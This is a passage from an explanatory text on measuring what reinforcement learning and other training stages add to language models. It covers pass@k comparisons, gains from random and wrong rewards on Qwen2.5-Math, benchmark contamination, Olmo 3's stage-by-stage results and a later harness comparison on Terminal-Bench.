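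nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, that the 2024 break occurred only at OpenAI and that Anthropic had a similar one in late 2025. A cause that affected the whole industry at once, such as a change in the benchmarks, would not produce this pattern, though it could arise if OpenAI adopted a training method at scale before Anthropic did. But if each company adopted RL, long answers and larger budgets together, the two dates don't distinguish their effects.

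### Does reinforcement learning add ability or draw it out?

RL training raised R1-Zero's AIME score by 55 points. It may have taught the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or the base model may already have solved them occasionally and RL made the successful approach common. The second explanation is an example of elicitation, which means getting a model to show an ability it already has.

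Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to distinguish the two with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A benchmark's pass@k is the average of the pass@k values for its problems. Suppose a benchmark has two problems, A and B. The base model solves A in 30% of attempts and B in 1%. After RL, the model solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B.

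| | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Base model** | 15.5% | 53% | 82% |
| **After RL** | 45% | 50% | 50% |

RL nearly triples the score with one attempt. The base model is slightly ahead with ten attempts and far ahead with a hundred, because it eventually also solves B.

Yue and colleagues found crossings of this kind in real models. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 base models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B, with versions that other researchers had trained by RL. Each base model and its RL version got the same prompt, without solved examples, and the same sampling settings. On all six mathematics benchmarks, the RL versions scored higher at k = 1, but the base models scored higher once k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 points at k = 128. Two other RL models that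 were especially strong on the 2024 AIME began nearly 30 points ahead of their base models but still fell behind as k increased.

Yue and colleagues also tracked models during RL and found that the score for a single attempt rose while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. The base models already gave high probability to the reasoning that the RL versions produced. They conclude that current RL makes correct solutions easier to find but doesn't create new kinds of reasoning, whereas they found that distillation, which is fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers, could. This agrees with the long-document experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which examples taught a strategy that RL had only weakly encouraged. Some Qwen models improved even when their training rewarded wrong or random answers, which is further evidence that RL draws out abilities the base model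 already has.

Lucky guesses are a serious problem for the method. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems, those solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. Leaving out one ambiguous case, the base model had at least one sound solution to 5 of 6 problems, and the RL version to 4 of 6. On GSM8K, the base model had 24 of 25 and the RL version 23 of 25. The researchers also used coding tests, which are harder to pass by luck, but the starting models for those had already been through instruction tuning or distillation.

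Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) raised the same objection in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They counted a correct answer only if another language model also judged its reasoning correct. By this measure, an RL-trained version of Qwen2.5-32B stayed ahead of its base model on recent AIME problems even at large k. The judge can make mistakes, but it checked far more answers than anyone could read by hand. So on AIME, at least part of the crossing between the pass@k curves seems to come from base models reaching correct answers through faulty reasoning.

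Even with perfect checking, one sound solution in 128 attempts shows that the base model can solve a problem, but finding none shows only that solutions are rare. If the base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a sample of 1,024 will miss it about 90% of the time, and RL that raised the rate to 50% would look as if it had created the ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random typing would solve every problem given enough attempts, so "within the base model's ability" has to mean within some practical number of attempts. Average pass@k also doesn't show which problems changed. An RL version could solve several problems that its base model never does and still have the lower curve, because it had lost others.

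A higher pass@100 also doesn't make a model more useful to someone who can't tell which of its hundred answers is right. The improvement from 15.5% to 45% in the example is what matters to a student with a mathematics problem. A programmer with good tests could run the base model many times and keep whatever passes, so the loss of problem B does matter to them.

### Longer training and harder tasks

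Most of the models that Yue and colleagues tested had short RL runs on familiar kinds of problem. One of the coding models trained for 832 steps on 12,000 problems. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. On some tasks, the trained model solved problems that the starting model had failed in every attempt. The gains at large k were greatest where the starting model was weak. On some mathematics tests where it was already strong, pass@k at large k fell, much as Yue and colleagues would predict. The starting model had already learned from R1's answers, so the experiment doesn't show what RL can add to an ordinary base model.

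Invented tasks allow a stricter test, because researchers can make sure they were not in the pretraining text. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues made up functions that rearrange strings of letters and gave them meaningless names. They first taught a model each function by fine-tuning, then used RL on problems that applied one function to the output of another. The model learned to combine functions it had not seen together, and to handle longer combinations than those in training. RL on single functions did not produce this skill. The model already knew each function, so whether combining them counts as a new ability is partly a question of definition, but it could not combine them reliably before RL.

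The way GRPO works suggests why difficulty matters so much. GRPO learns nothing from problems the model never solves, and on problems the model often solves, it mostly just makes success more frequent. The more interesting cases are problems the model solves only occasionally. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) found that GRPO tends to reinforce correct solutions that were already likely and neglect rare ones, and addressed this by giving the rare ones extra reward.

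Another remedy is a curriculum, which starts with easier problems and moves to harder ones as the model improves. By the time the model reaches a problem it had almost no chance of solving at first, it may solve it occasionally, which gives RL enough successes to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that such training can take a model beyond what its base model can do. If so, the crossing curves of 2025 reflect particular training recipes more than a limit of RL.

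Outsiders can't run the test on o3, because it requires sampling from a base model that OpenAI keeps private. They could run it on R1-Zero, since DeepSeek has published the weights from before and after RL, but sampling a thousand answers per problem from a 671-billion-parameter model is expensive.

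## Qwen2.5-Math: gains from random and wrong rewards

DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for correct answers and its scores rose, so it seems natural to credit the reward. Testing this requires repeating the same training with a different reward. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, did so with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters that its developer had specialised in mathematics. They used GRPO with 16 answers per problem and changed the rule that gave each answer a 1 or a 0. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. These were the gains after 300 training steps:

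| Reward | An answer earned 1 if | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer** | it matched the known solution | 29.1 |
| **Majority vote** | it matched the most common of 64 answers the model gave before training | 27.1 |
| **Wrong answer** | it matched that most common answer, on problems where that answer was wrong | 24.1 |
| **Random** | a coin flip came up heads | 21.4 |
| **Format only** | it had something in the box for the final answer | 13.8 |

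Someone who had run only the first version would have attributed the entire 29-point gain to checking answers. Rewards assigned by coin flip produced almost three-quarters of that gain, even though they contain no information about mathematics.

Other base models responded differently. OLMo2-7B started at 9.0% and gained 15.5 points from correct answers, but nothing substantial from the other rewards. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct started at 36.8% and gained about 7 points from correct answers and from majority vote, but nothing from the other three. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose relative of Qwen2.5-Math, improved clearly under all four non-random rewards. How much a reward helped depended heavily on the base model, an interaction between reward design and pretraining.

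### A habit of writing code

Qwen2.5-Math-7B often solves a problem by writing a Python program and predicting its output, since it could not run code in these tests. Before RL, 65% of its MATH-500 answers contained Python. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training on random rewards eventually raised the share of answers containing Python to 95.6%.

If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this shift would have raised the overall score by about 10 points, to 0.956 × 60.9 + 0.044 × 28.0 = 59.5%. That is just under half of the gain from random rewards. The estimate is rough because the problems the model switched to solving with code may have been easier or harder than the ones it already solved that way.

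Shao and colleagues also encouraged code writing directly by making every answer begin "Let's solve this using Python". This raised Qwen2.5-Math's score by 15.0 points without any training. The same opening lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2% and that of Qwen2.5-7B from 41.6% to 22.2%. Qwen2.5-7B already wrote code in 92% of its answers but did better without it, and most of its gain from RL came from no longer writing code.

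When responses also had to avoid Python to be rewarded, the format-only reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the wrong-answer reward worked as well as before on MATH-500. Habits other than writing code must therefore matter too. One may be avoiding repetition, since rewarding that alone also improved the model. The researchers also suggest that rewarding wrong answers can work because many are close to the right answer, so the reasoning behind them is largely sound, and because a response has to give a readable answer to match one.

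With correct rewards, by contrast, the share of answers with code rose at first, then fell as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary language. The researchers take this as a sign that correct rewards taught the model something, but whether RL adds ability in general is still disputed.

### How clipping can favour habits

GRPO compares each reward with the group's average. When rewards are random and most of the rewarded answers are right, most of the penalised ones are right too. These two effects cancel on average, so the number of right answers that were rewarded doesn't explain the gains from random rewards.

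Shao and colleagues traced a possible bias to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how far one round of updates can move the model. In their set-up, the algorithm collects a batch of answers and makes eight updates from it. For each token, let R be its current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer, and let A be the answer's advantage. The algorithm tries to increase

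min(R × A, clip(R) × A)

where clip(R) is R restricted to the range from 0.8 to 1.2. Once the clipped value applies, a small change in the token's probability no longer changes the objective, so the token has no effect on the update. Suppose that A is +1 or −1 with equal chance. The effect on the token's probability is then:

| Current ratio R | When A = +1 | When A = −1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
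| **Below 0.8** | upward, 1 | none | upward, ½ |
| **0.8 to 1.2** | upward, 1 | downward, 1 | none |
| **Above 1.2** | none | downward, 1 | downward, ½ |

Within the range, random rewards cancel out. Outside it, the average effect brings the token back towards its earlier probability. But common and rare tokens have different room to move:

- A token with a probability of 0.85 would have to exceed 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02 to meet the downward push, which is impossible. It can still meet the upward push, by falling below 0.68.
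- A token with a probability of 0.02 meets the downward push as soon as it rises above 0.024.

Common tokens can therefore keep gaining probability while rare ones can't, so over many updates the model should write more of what it already tends to write, which for Qwen2.5-Math includes Python. In the experiments, the average probability of the model's tokens rose with clipping and stayed roughly constant without it. Without clipping, random rewards also no longer reliably improved scores, although some runs still reached high scores by chance.

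Later work has cast doubt on how much clipping explains. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues gave random rewards to four RL algorithms. Scores stayed flat with the two algorithms that follow the reward's average effect without bias. PPO and GRPO, which both use clipping, changed scores considerably, but GRPO raised them with one random seed and lowered them with another. In a toy problem with two equally good choices, GRPO drifted towards the one more likely at the start. The bias towards likelier choices is therefore real, but chance may outweigh it in a full training run.

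In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) used the same main settings as the original study but found the opposite result. Their runs often improved without clipping and could get worse with it. Clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens, and they calculate that the rest of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This ratio is limited evidence because it ignores direction. Under random rewards, the larger part has no consistent direction and tends to cancel over many updates, while even a small bias accumulates.

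Chen and colleagues argue instead that strong models benefit because most of their answers are already right. If n of 16 answers are right, random rewards reduce the total advantage of those answers by an average of n(16 − n)/16 compared with correct rewards. The reduction is 4 when 8 answers are right and 1.75 when 14 are. This helps explain why strong models train more steadily. It doesn't explain why they improve, because the average reduction equals the entire advantage that correct rewards would have given, which leaves nothing useful to learn from.

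Their experiments show that the effect isn't confined to Qwen-Math. A Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards without clipping, before training broke down. It made comparable gains with clipping. However, the researchers note that both the base Llama model and DeepSeek-R1 show signs of having seen MATH-500 in training.

### Memorised questions

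MATH-500 had been public for years when Qwen2.5 appeared, and its problems and solutions are easy to find online. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the models had memorised MATH-500 by giving each model the first 60% of a question and checking whether it could produce the remaining 40% word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
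| **MATH-500** | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| **AMC** | 42.2% | 0% |
| **AIME 2024** | 20.0% | 0% |
| **AIME 2025** | 0% | 0% |
| **LiveMathBench, May 2025** | 0% | 0% |

The last two benchmarks appeared after the models, and neither model could complete their questions. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated questions, compared with 49.4% of the complete questions in the reward experiment, which used a different prompt. This result is very hard to explain without contamination.

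Wu and colleagues repeated the RL experiment on arithmetic problems that a program had just generated, with 5 or 10 calculation steps each. Exact answers often had many decimal places, so the researchers gave partial credit for close answers. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B beyond the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. Random rewards gave unstable results with little or no gain, and reversing the correct rewards quickly ruined performance. Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards had helped the model recall answers rather than reason.

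The truncated questions are strong evidence that the model had seen the benchmark, but the arithmetic experiment is weaker evidence that recall caused the gains. Long calculations differ from MATH-500 problems in more than novelty, so a habit that helps with one may not help with the other. AIME 2025 is closer to MATH-500. On AIME 2024, random and wrong-answer rewards each added 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct-answer rewards. On AIME 2025, the changes from all rewards except correct-answer ones ranged from −0.4 to 4.5 points. Because each year's set has only 30 questions, Shao and colleagues caution against reading much into differences under about 2 points.

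Memorised final answers can't be the whole explanation either, because the model stayed accurate when researchers changed the numbers in familiar problems. However, it stopped using code when they rewrote the problems as different stories. It may have memorised methods along with answers. If its pretraining text contained benchmark problems with Python solutions, the model would have both memorised those solutions and learned to use code, and RL could have strengthened the two together.

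*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memorisation account with an analysis of the network's layers. But it treats every question the model got wrong before RL and right afterwards as leaked. This assumes that memorisation explains those gains, which is the point in dispute. RL could also have corrected some of those answers by changing the model's habits.

### Starting scores that were too low

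The size of the gains also depends on the starting score of 49.4%, which critics consider too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared RL papers, including this one, and compared their starting scores with developers' own figures and standardised test results. They found that most of the papers substantially understated the starting model's performance. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when properly tested. The standardised scores came from Hochlehnert and colleagues' *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), which lists Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 64.3% on MATH-500.

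The gains are smaller when measured from that starting score. One-shot RL, another of the seven methods, trains on a single problem with its correct answer. The table includes a replication of it by Shao and colleagues.

| Training | Score afterwards | Gain over 49.4% | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct answers** | 78.5% | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| **One-shot RL** | 75.4% | 26.0 | 11.1 |
| **Random rewards** | 70.8% | 21.4 | 6.5 |
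| **Format only** | 63.2% | 13.8 | −1.1 |

By this calculation, the format-only reward produced no gain beyond what a better test of the starting model would have shown. However, the last column mixes two test set-ups, and the better one might also have raised the trained models' scores. A fair comparison would test the model before and after training in both set-ups.

Shao and colleagues tested how changing the prompt affected the starting model's score. The model scored 49.4% with the default prompt, 63.2% with a prompt from another RL project, and 68.8% with a passage of Latin placeholder text. The last score came within 2 points of the score after training on random rewards. When the researchers applied RL with three ordinary prompts, which started at 49.4%, 55.8% and 63.2%, the final scores were similar, so the measured gain from RL was largest with the worst prompt. Much of the improvement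 from RL seems to be improvement that a better prompt also provides.

Formatting accounts for only some of the difference between prompts. The scoring program could read 78.9% of answers with the default prompt and 84.1% with the Latin text. With a third prompt it could read 93.1%, but the model scored only 61.6%. Wu and colleagues found that the Qwen base models did much better without the official chat template, and that RL largely brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B up to the score it could already reach without the template.

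### Placebo rewards

Researchers still disagreed about the mechanism in late 2026. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the conflicting results to differences in how well models already fit the task. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of RL with imperfect rewards, lists clipping, contamination and model strength as competing explanations. It leaves the question open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models.

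There is more agreement about how to test a reward. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues say that random rewards can produce large gains that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends using such rewards as a control, much as a drug trial uses a placebo. Before crediting a new reward with a gain, a researcher should make at least four comparisons:

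- **A random reward**, with the same algorithm, problems and number of updates. Any gain it produces can't come from information in the reward.
- **A format-only reward**, to find out how much the model gains from presenting its answers properly.
- **The starting model with a good prompt**, to find out what was available without training.
- **A second model family**, because habits and memorised questions from one pretraining corpus may not exist in another.

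Rewarding correct answers raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by only 7.7 points more than random rewards did. That difference doesn't measure everything the model learned from being rewarded for correct answers, because the two rewards changed its reasoning in different ways. OLMo2-7B gained about half as much as Qwen from rewards for correct answers but almost nothing from random rewards, so its smaller gain is better evidence that checking answers mattered.

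A placebo run needs repeating because the score from a single run can rise or fall by chance. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compares coin-flip rewards with correct rewards on checkpoints from several model families, including OLMo and SmolLM2. In one series of ten checkpoints, neither reward changed the earliest checkpoint's score. On each of the other nine, correct rewards raised the score in both runs. Coin flips raised it in 26 of 72 runs and lowered it in 45, so a researcher who tried only one or two runs could easily have reported a gain.

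*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies the control to software agents. Its method adds a second reward, based on rankings of the agent's behaviour, to the usual reward for passing tests. Average accuracy was 31.0% with the test reward alone and 33.2% with the best version of the method. Replacing the second reward with random numbers in the same range gave 30.9%. The 2.2-point gain therefore depended on the rankings, not just on adding another reward of that size.

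## Open training pipelines: measuring the gain at every stage

The dispute over Qwen2.5-Math has been hard to settle partly because its developer published the weights but not the training text. Outsiders have to infer from the model's behaviour which benchmark problems that text contained. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes much more about its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, for which the institute released the data, the code and a copy of the model from every stage of training.

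### One model after six stages

The 7-billion-parameter model was first trained on 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, code and similar text. Mid-training added 100 billion tokens, with much more mathematics, code and question answering. Training on another 50 billion tokens, a third of them from long documents, increased the amount of text the model could handle at once from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens.

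To make the reasoning model Olmo 3 Think, the team fine-tuned the result on about 2.3 million examples with written-out reasoning. The team then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two given answers without a separate reward model. The last stage was RL on mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat.

| After | MATH | Base coding suite | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
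|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pretraining** | 12.2 | 19.8 | – | – |
| **Mid-training** | 41.4 | 31.9 | – | – |
| **Long-context training** | 39.8 | 30.6 | – | – |
| **Supervised fine-tuning** | 94.4 | – | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| **Preference training** | 92.4 | – | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| **RL** | 95.1 | – | 75.2 | 88.2 |

The gaps are there because the team tested base and post-trained models on different suites. The base coding suite averages several programming benchmarks, LiveCodeBench is a harder set of programming problems, and IFEval is the instruction-following test from the InstructGPT section.

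Mid-training more than tripled the MATH score, using less than 2% as many tokens as pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning added the most points to that score. Preference training mainly helped coding, and RL mainly helped instruction following. The RL prompts used constraints drawn partly from IFEval, so some of the 12.3-point gain on IFEval came from training on the test task. But the score on IFBench, whose constraints the model had not seen, also rose by 13.3 points, from 28.3 to 41.6.

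It would be easy to conclude that RL teaches instruction following and does little for mathematics or code. The same base model also led to Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without reasoning at length first and had its own data for all three post-training stages. These are the points that RL added to each version:

| | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Olmo 3 Think 7B** | 1.9 | 0.1 | 12.3 |
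| **Olmo 3 Instruct 7B** | 12.1 | 10.7 | 3.6 |

The pattern is reversed. A likely reason is that Think had already learned to write long solutions from its fine-tuning examples. Before RL, Think scored 62.7% on AIME 2025 and Instruct scored 20.4%, so RL had much more room to improve Instruct.

The gain from a stage also depends on how long the stage runs. The team first released the 32-billion-parameter Think model after 750 steps of RL, then continued the same run to 2,300 steps. IFBench rose from 47.6% to 68.1% and AIME 2025 from 72.5% to 78.1%, while LiveCodeBench hardly changed. The team stopped because it ran out of computing power, even though scores were still rising.

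### What the rows leave out

The 54.6-point rise on MATH at supervised fine-tuning doesn't measure the effect of fine-tuning alone, because the test conditions changed at the same stage. The suite for post-trained models allows answers of up to 32,768 tokens and provides no solved examples. It would understate a base model's ability, because base models often fail to finish their answers or present them properly. Testing each model in its own suite avoids this problem, but the two sets of scores can't be subtracted to measure the gain from training.

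Ettinger and colleagues found an extreme case of this when they added chat data to small mid-training experiments. When the data contained the special tokens that mark conversation turns, the model's GSM8K score fell from 49.4% to 0. The model had started writing those tokens in its answers, so the scoring program couldn't parse the answers. With ordinary text in place of the tokens, the score was 46.0%. Someone looking only at the scores would have thought the chat data had ruined the model's arithmetic.

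The long-context row is misleading in another way, because its 1.6-point loss on MATH could lead a reader to drop a stage that later training relied on. The answers that Ettinger and colleagues sampled during RL averaged 14,628 tokens, but the model could handle only 8,192 before the long-context stage. The gains from long reasoning appear in the later rows, even though this stage made that reasoning possible.

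Each row also measures a gain on top of all the rows above it, and the credit depends on that order. For preference training and RL, the team filled in the missing combinations. In a separate experiment with the 7-billion-parameter model, it applied each stage alone and then both, with 1,000 steps of RL:

| After supervised fine-tuning | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing more** | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
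| **Preference training** | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| **RL** | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| **Preference training, then RL** | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

On AIME 2025, RL raised the fine-tuned model's score from 57.6 to 62.4, a gain of 4.8 points. After preference training, it raised the score from 62.7 to 64.2, a gain of only 1.5. The interaction between the two stages is therefore 1.5 − 4.8 = −3.3 points, and on LiveCodeBench it is −4.6. The stages partly replace each other on mathematics and code, so whichever comes second adds less than it would alone. On IFEval, nearly all the improvement comes from RL, with or without preference training.

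These interactions are larger than the noise from repeating a test, which has a standard deviation of about 0.3 points on LiveCodeBench and 0.5 on the 2024 AIME. But the team trained each version only once, and chose the RL problems separately for each starting model, so the RL training was not quite the same across models.

### Data that changes stages

Much of the data in Olmo 3's mid-training, such as instructions with responses and worked reasoning, looks like post-training data. *Olmo 3* still counts mid-training as part of building the base model. Nathan Lambert, who helped build Olmo 3, does not count it that way in Interconnects.

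To measure how much depends on this, the team ran mid-training with and without the instruction data and reasoning traces, keeping the number of tokens the same. Including them raised the average score on base mathematics tests from 43.1 to 48.7 and improved the results on every other group of tests. If the team had saved these examples for supervised fine-tuning, the finished model might have been about as good, but the table would have shown a weaker base model and a larger gain from post-training.

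The choice of mid-training data can matter more than whether the stage is included at all. A mixture weighted towards mathematics, code and reasoning scored 60.8 on the mathematics tests, while one weighted towards general questions scored 27.5. The first mixture did worse on multiple-choice questions outside science, scoring 69.6 against 78.1. Any gain measured for mid-training is therefore specific to the mixture used.

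Some of the credit for Olmo 3's gains belongs to models trained outside its pipeline. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini generated some of the reasoning in its mid-training data, and QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 generated most of the reasoning in its fine-tuning data. Other companies had trained several of these models with RL. A table of Olmo 3's gains by stage records the benefit of this data under mid-training and supervised fine-tuning, even though RL on other models helped produce it.

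The way a stage uses its data also matters, and moving data from one stage to another can turn a gain into a loss. For preference training, the preferred answers came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones from the far weaker Qwen3 0.6B. When the team fine-tuned a development model on the preferred answers alone, its average over ten tests fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they instead trained it to prefer those answers over the rejected ones, the average rose to 72.9.

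Researchers who have the training data can also test directly for the effects of contamination. Ettinger and colleagues searched the mid-training text for benchmark questions, removed what they found, and compared a run on the cleaned text with a matching run on the original. Scores on MATH and two reading-comprehension tests fell after the removal. The GSM8K score rose, even though the original text had contained the whole benchmark, possibly because the leaked questions were in a different format from the test. So finding a leak doesn't show that it raised the score.

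### Controlling what the model has seen

All of Olmo 3's data is public, but nobody can list every skill a model might learn from 5.9 trillion tokens. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by generating all the text themselves. They trained models with 100 million parameters on arithmetic word problems about zoos, schools and film festivals, and defined each problem's difficulty by the number of operations needed to solve it.

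A program counted a solution as correct only if every required step and the final answer were right. This ruled out the lucky guesses that complicated earlier pass@k comparisons.

In the main experiment, the researchers pretrained one base model on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then applied GRPO to copies of that model, training each copy on about 200,000 problems from a different range of difficulty.

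- On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised the score for a single attempt but never pass@128, whichever range it trained on.
- On harder problems, RL on 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by as much as 42 percentage points. The gain extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved and RL had not included.
- When RL used problems that were too easy (7 to 10 operations) or too hard (17 to 20), rewards soon stopped rising.

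This explains much of the disagreement between the studies in the section on reasoning models. Yue and colleagues tested RL mostly on familiar kinds of mathematics and code, where this experiment also showed no gain at large k. Yuan and colleagues used invented functions that no base model could have learned to combine.

The researchers next held RL fixed and varied pretraining. In pretraining, the models saw problems of every difficulty in one setting, such as the zoo, but only the simplest two-operation problems in another. RL then trained them on both settings equally. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, RL failed to teach the models to solve harder problems there. At 1%, RL succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points.

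In another experiment, the researchers varied the share of the harder problems within the pretraining range. With a 20% share, RL added more than 22 points on problems with 15 to 20 operations. With larger shares, the final scores were higher, but RL added less. More pretraining can therefore either increase or reduce the gain from RL, because a base model needs some grounding before RL works at all, but beyond a certain point further preparation leaves less for RL to improve.

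To compare mid-training with RL fairly, Zhang and colleagues converted both to the same unit of computing. For a model with P parameters, ordinary training takes about 6P operations per token. RL takes about 10P: 2P to write the answer, 2P to check it against a reference copy of the model and 6P to update the weights. So

equivalent training tokens = (10/6) × problems × answers per problem × tokens per answer

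RL on 102,400 problems, with six answers per problem and 2,048 tokens per answer, uses as much compute as mid-training on 2.1 billion tokens. The researchers split compute budgets like this between the two stages. RL and most of the mid-training used problems with 11 to 14 operations. Single-attempt scores on problems of that difficulty were best when RL got 20% of the compute, while scores on problems with 15 to 20 operations were best when it got 80%. On these harder problems, a combination of the two stages beat RL alone by 10.8 points. But with budgets of 8.4 billion tokens or more, RL alone had the highest pass@128 on the hardest problems. The value of mid-training therefore depended on the budget, the difficulty of the test and the number of attempts.

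They also varied the reward while keeping the base model and RL problems the same. Giving 20% of the reward for the final answer and 80% for correct steps raised single-attempt scores on the hardest problems by 4 to 5 points, compared with rewarding only the final answer.

The experiments isolate causes far more cleanly than Olmo 3's table does, but the numbers may not hold for large models. The 1% threshold comes from a tiny network trained only on arithmetic stories. Real pretraining text also has no sharp upper limit on difficulty, so a developer has to find suitable problems by sampling. The Olmo team did this by giving its 7-billion-parameter model eight attempts at each RL problem and dropping those it solved more than 62.5% of the time.

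### The best score for a given amount of pretraining

Most developers publish only finished models, but there are thousands of those. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 7,000 open models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate what good post-training can achieve from a given amount of pretraining. For each of six benchmarks they fitted an S-shaped boundary:

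attainable score = y₀ + L × σ(a + b × log₁₀ C)

Here C is the base model's pretraining compute, and the other letters are fitted constants. About 98% of models should score below the boundary, so the fitting procedure applies a penalty of 0.98 for every point a model scores above it and 0.02 for every point a model scores below it.

The researchers did not use the highest score, because one unusual model could set it. A fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on a set of hard BIG-Bench tasks. The next best model built on the same base scored 36%.

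At 10^24 operations, the boundary is 83% on IFEval, 54% on the hardest level of MATH and 56% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Official base models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, but far below it on IFEval and MATH. This fits the view that knowledge comes mostly from pretraining, while instruction following and mathematical reasoning gain more from later training. Some of the gap on IFEval and MATH may be due to the test format, which suits post-trained models better than base models.

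To test whether the boundary moved, the researchers fitted it to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. If post-training had not improved, about 2% of the newer models should exceed the old boundary. On four of the six benchmarks, the share was within 2 percentage points of that figure. On MATH, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, more models than expected exceeded the earliest boundary. Among about 2,400 further models released up to March 2026, MATH was again the main exception, and the boundary rose mostly for base models with a lot of pretraining.

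A second fit used model size and date instead of compute. Between the earliest and latest dates, the attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on MATH and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. The 54% for MATH at 10^24 operations comes from a fit that ignored dates, so it is a poor guide to what a recent model can reach.

Post-training can't be credited with the whole 91-point rise, because newer models of a given size have usually trained on more text, and that text contains more mathematics. Even at fixed compute, the boundary reflects both better post-training and better pretraining data, since C measures the number of operations and not the content of the training data. Zhang and colleagues present the boundary as a tool for planning budgets and describe compute as only one influence on scores.

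### What closed laboratories could make measurable

These methods would answer questions about closed models that outsiders can't answer from the finished products. If outsiders could train the base models of GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, they could apply the same public RL recipe to both. This would show whether the better base model gained more from the same RL, though it would not recreate o3. If they could sample answers from copies of o3 from just before and after RL, they could compare the two on pass@k, with the reasoning checked, without needing the weights.

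A checkpoint from before mid-training would help separate the gains of pretraining from those of post-training. Researchers could fine-tune that checkpoint and the finished base model on the same examples, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did with older and newer models. If this closed the gap between the two, mid-training had mostly given the model early practice that later training could also provide.

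Checkpoints don't reveal what was in the training data, so outsiders would still have to infer contamination from behaviour. They also show only the order of stages that the laboratory chose. Olmo 3's comparison of preference training and RL needed an extra training run without preference training. A closed laboratory would have to do that run itself or release enough for someone else to do it. Estimating a boundary like the one in *Prescriptive Scaling* would also require the compute figure for each base model and many independent attempts at post-training it.

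## Terminal-Bench 4: the same models in different harnesses

Outsiders can't retrain a closed model, but they can run it in different harnesses. In October 2026, Li and colleagues ran each of five models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3) in four harnesses on three benchmarks. They also tested Claude in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT in OpenAI's Codex, for a total of 66 configurations.

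The four harnesses differ widely. Pi provides the model with only four tools, for reading, writing and editing files and running commands, while DeepSeek Harness provides 26. OpenHands is an open platform for models from many developers. openJiuwen is a framework for building agents, and the researchers assembled a coding agent from its parts.

TUA-Bench has 120 general terminal tasks, and ALE-CLI has 99 tasks from professions such as finance and life science. Both give partial credit. The third benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4, consists of hard command-line tasks that an agent either passes or fails. Li and colleagues used the 63 that don't need a high-end graphics chip.

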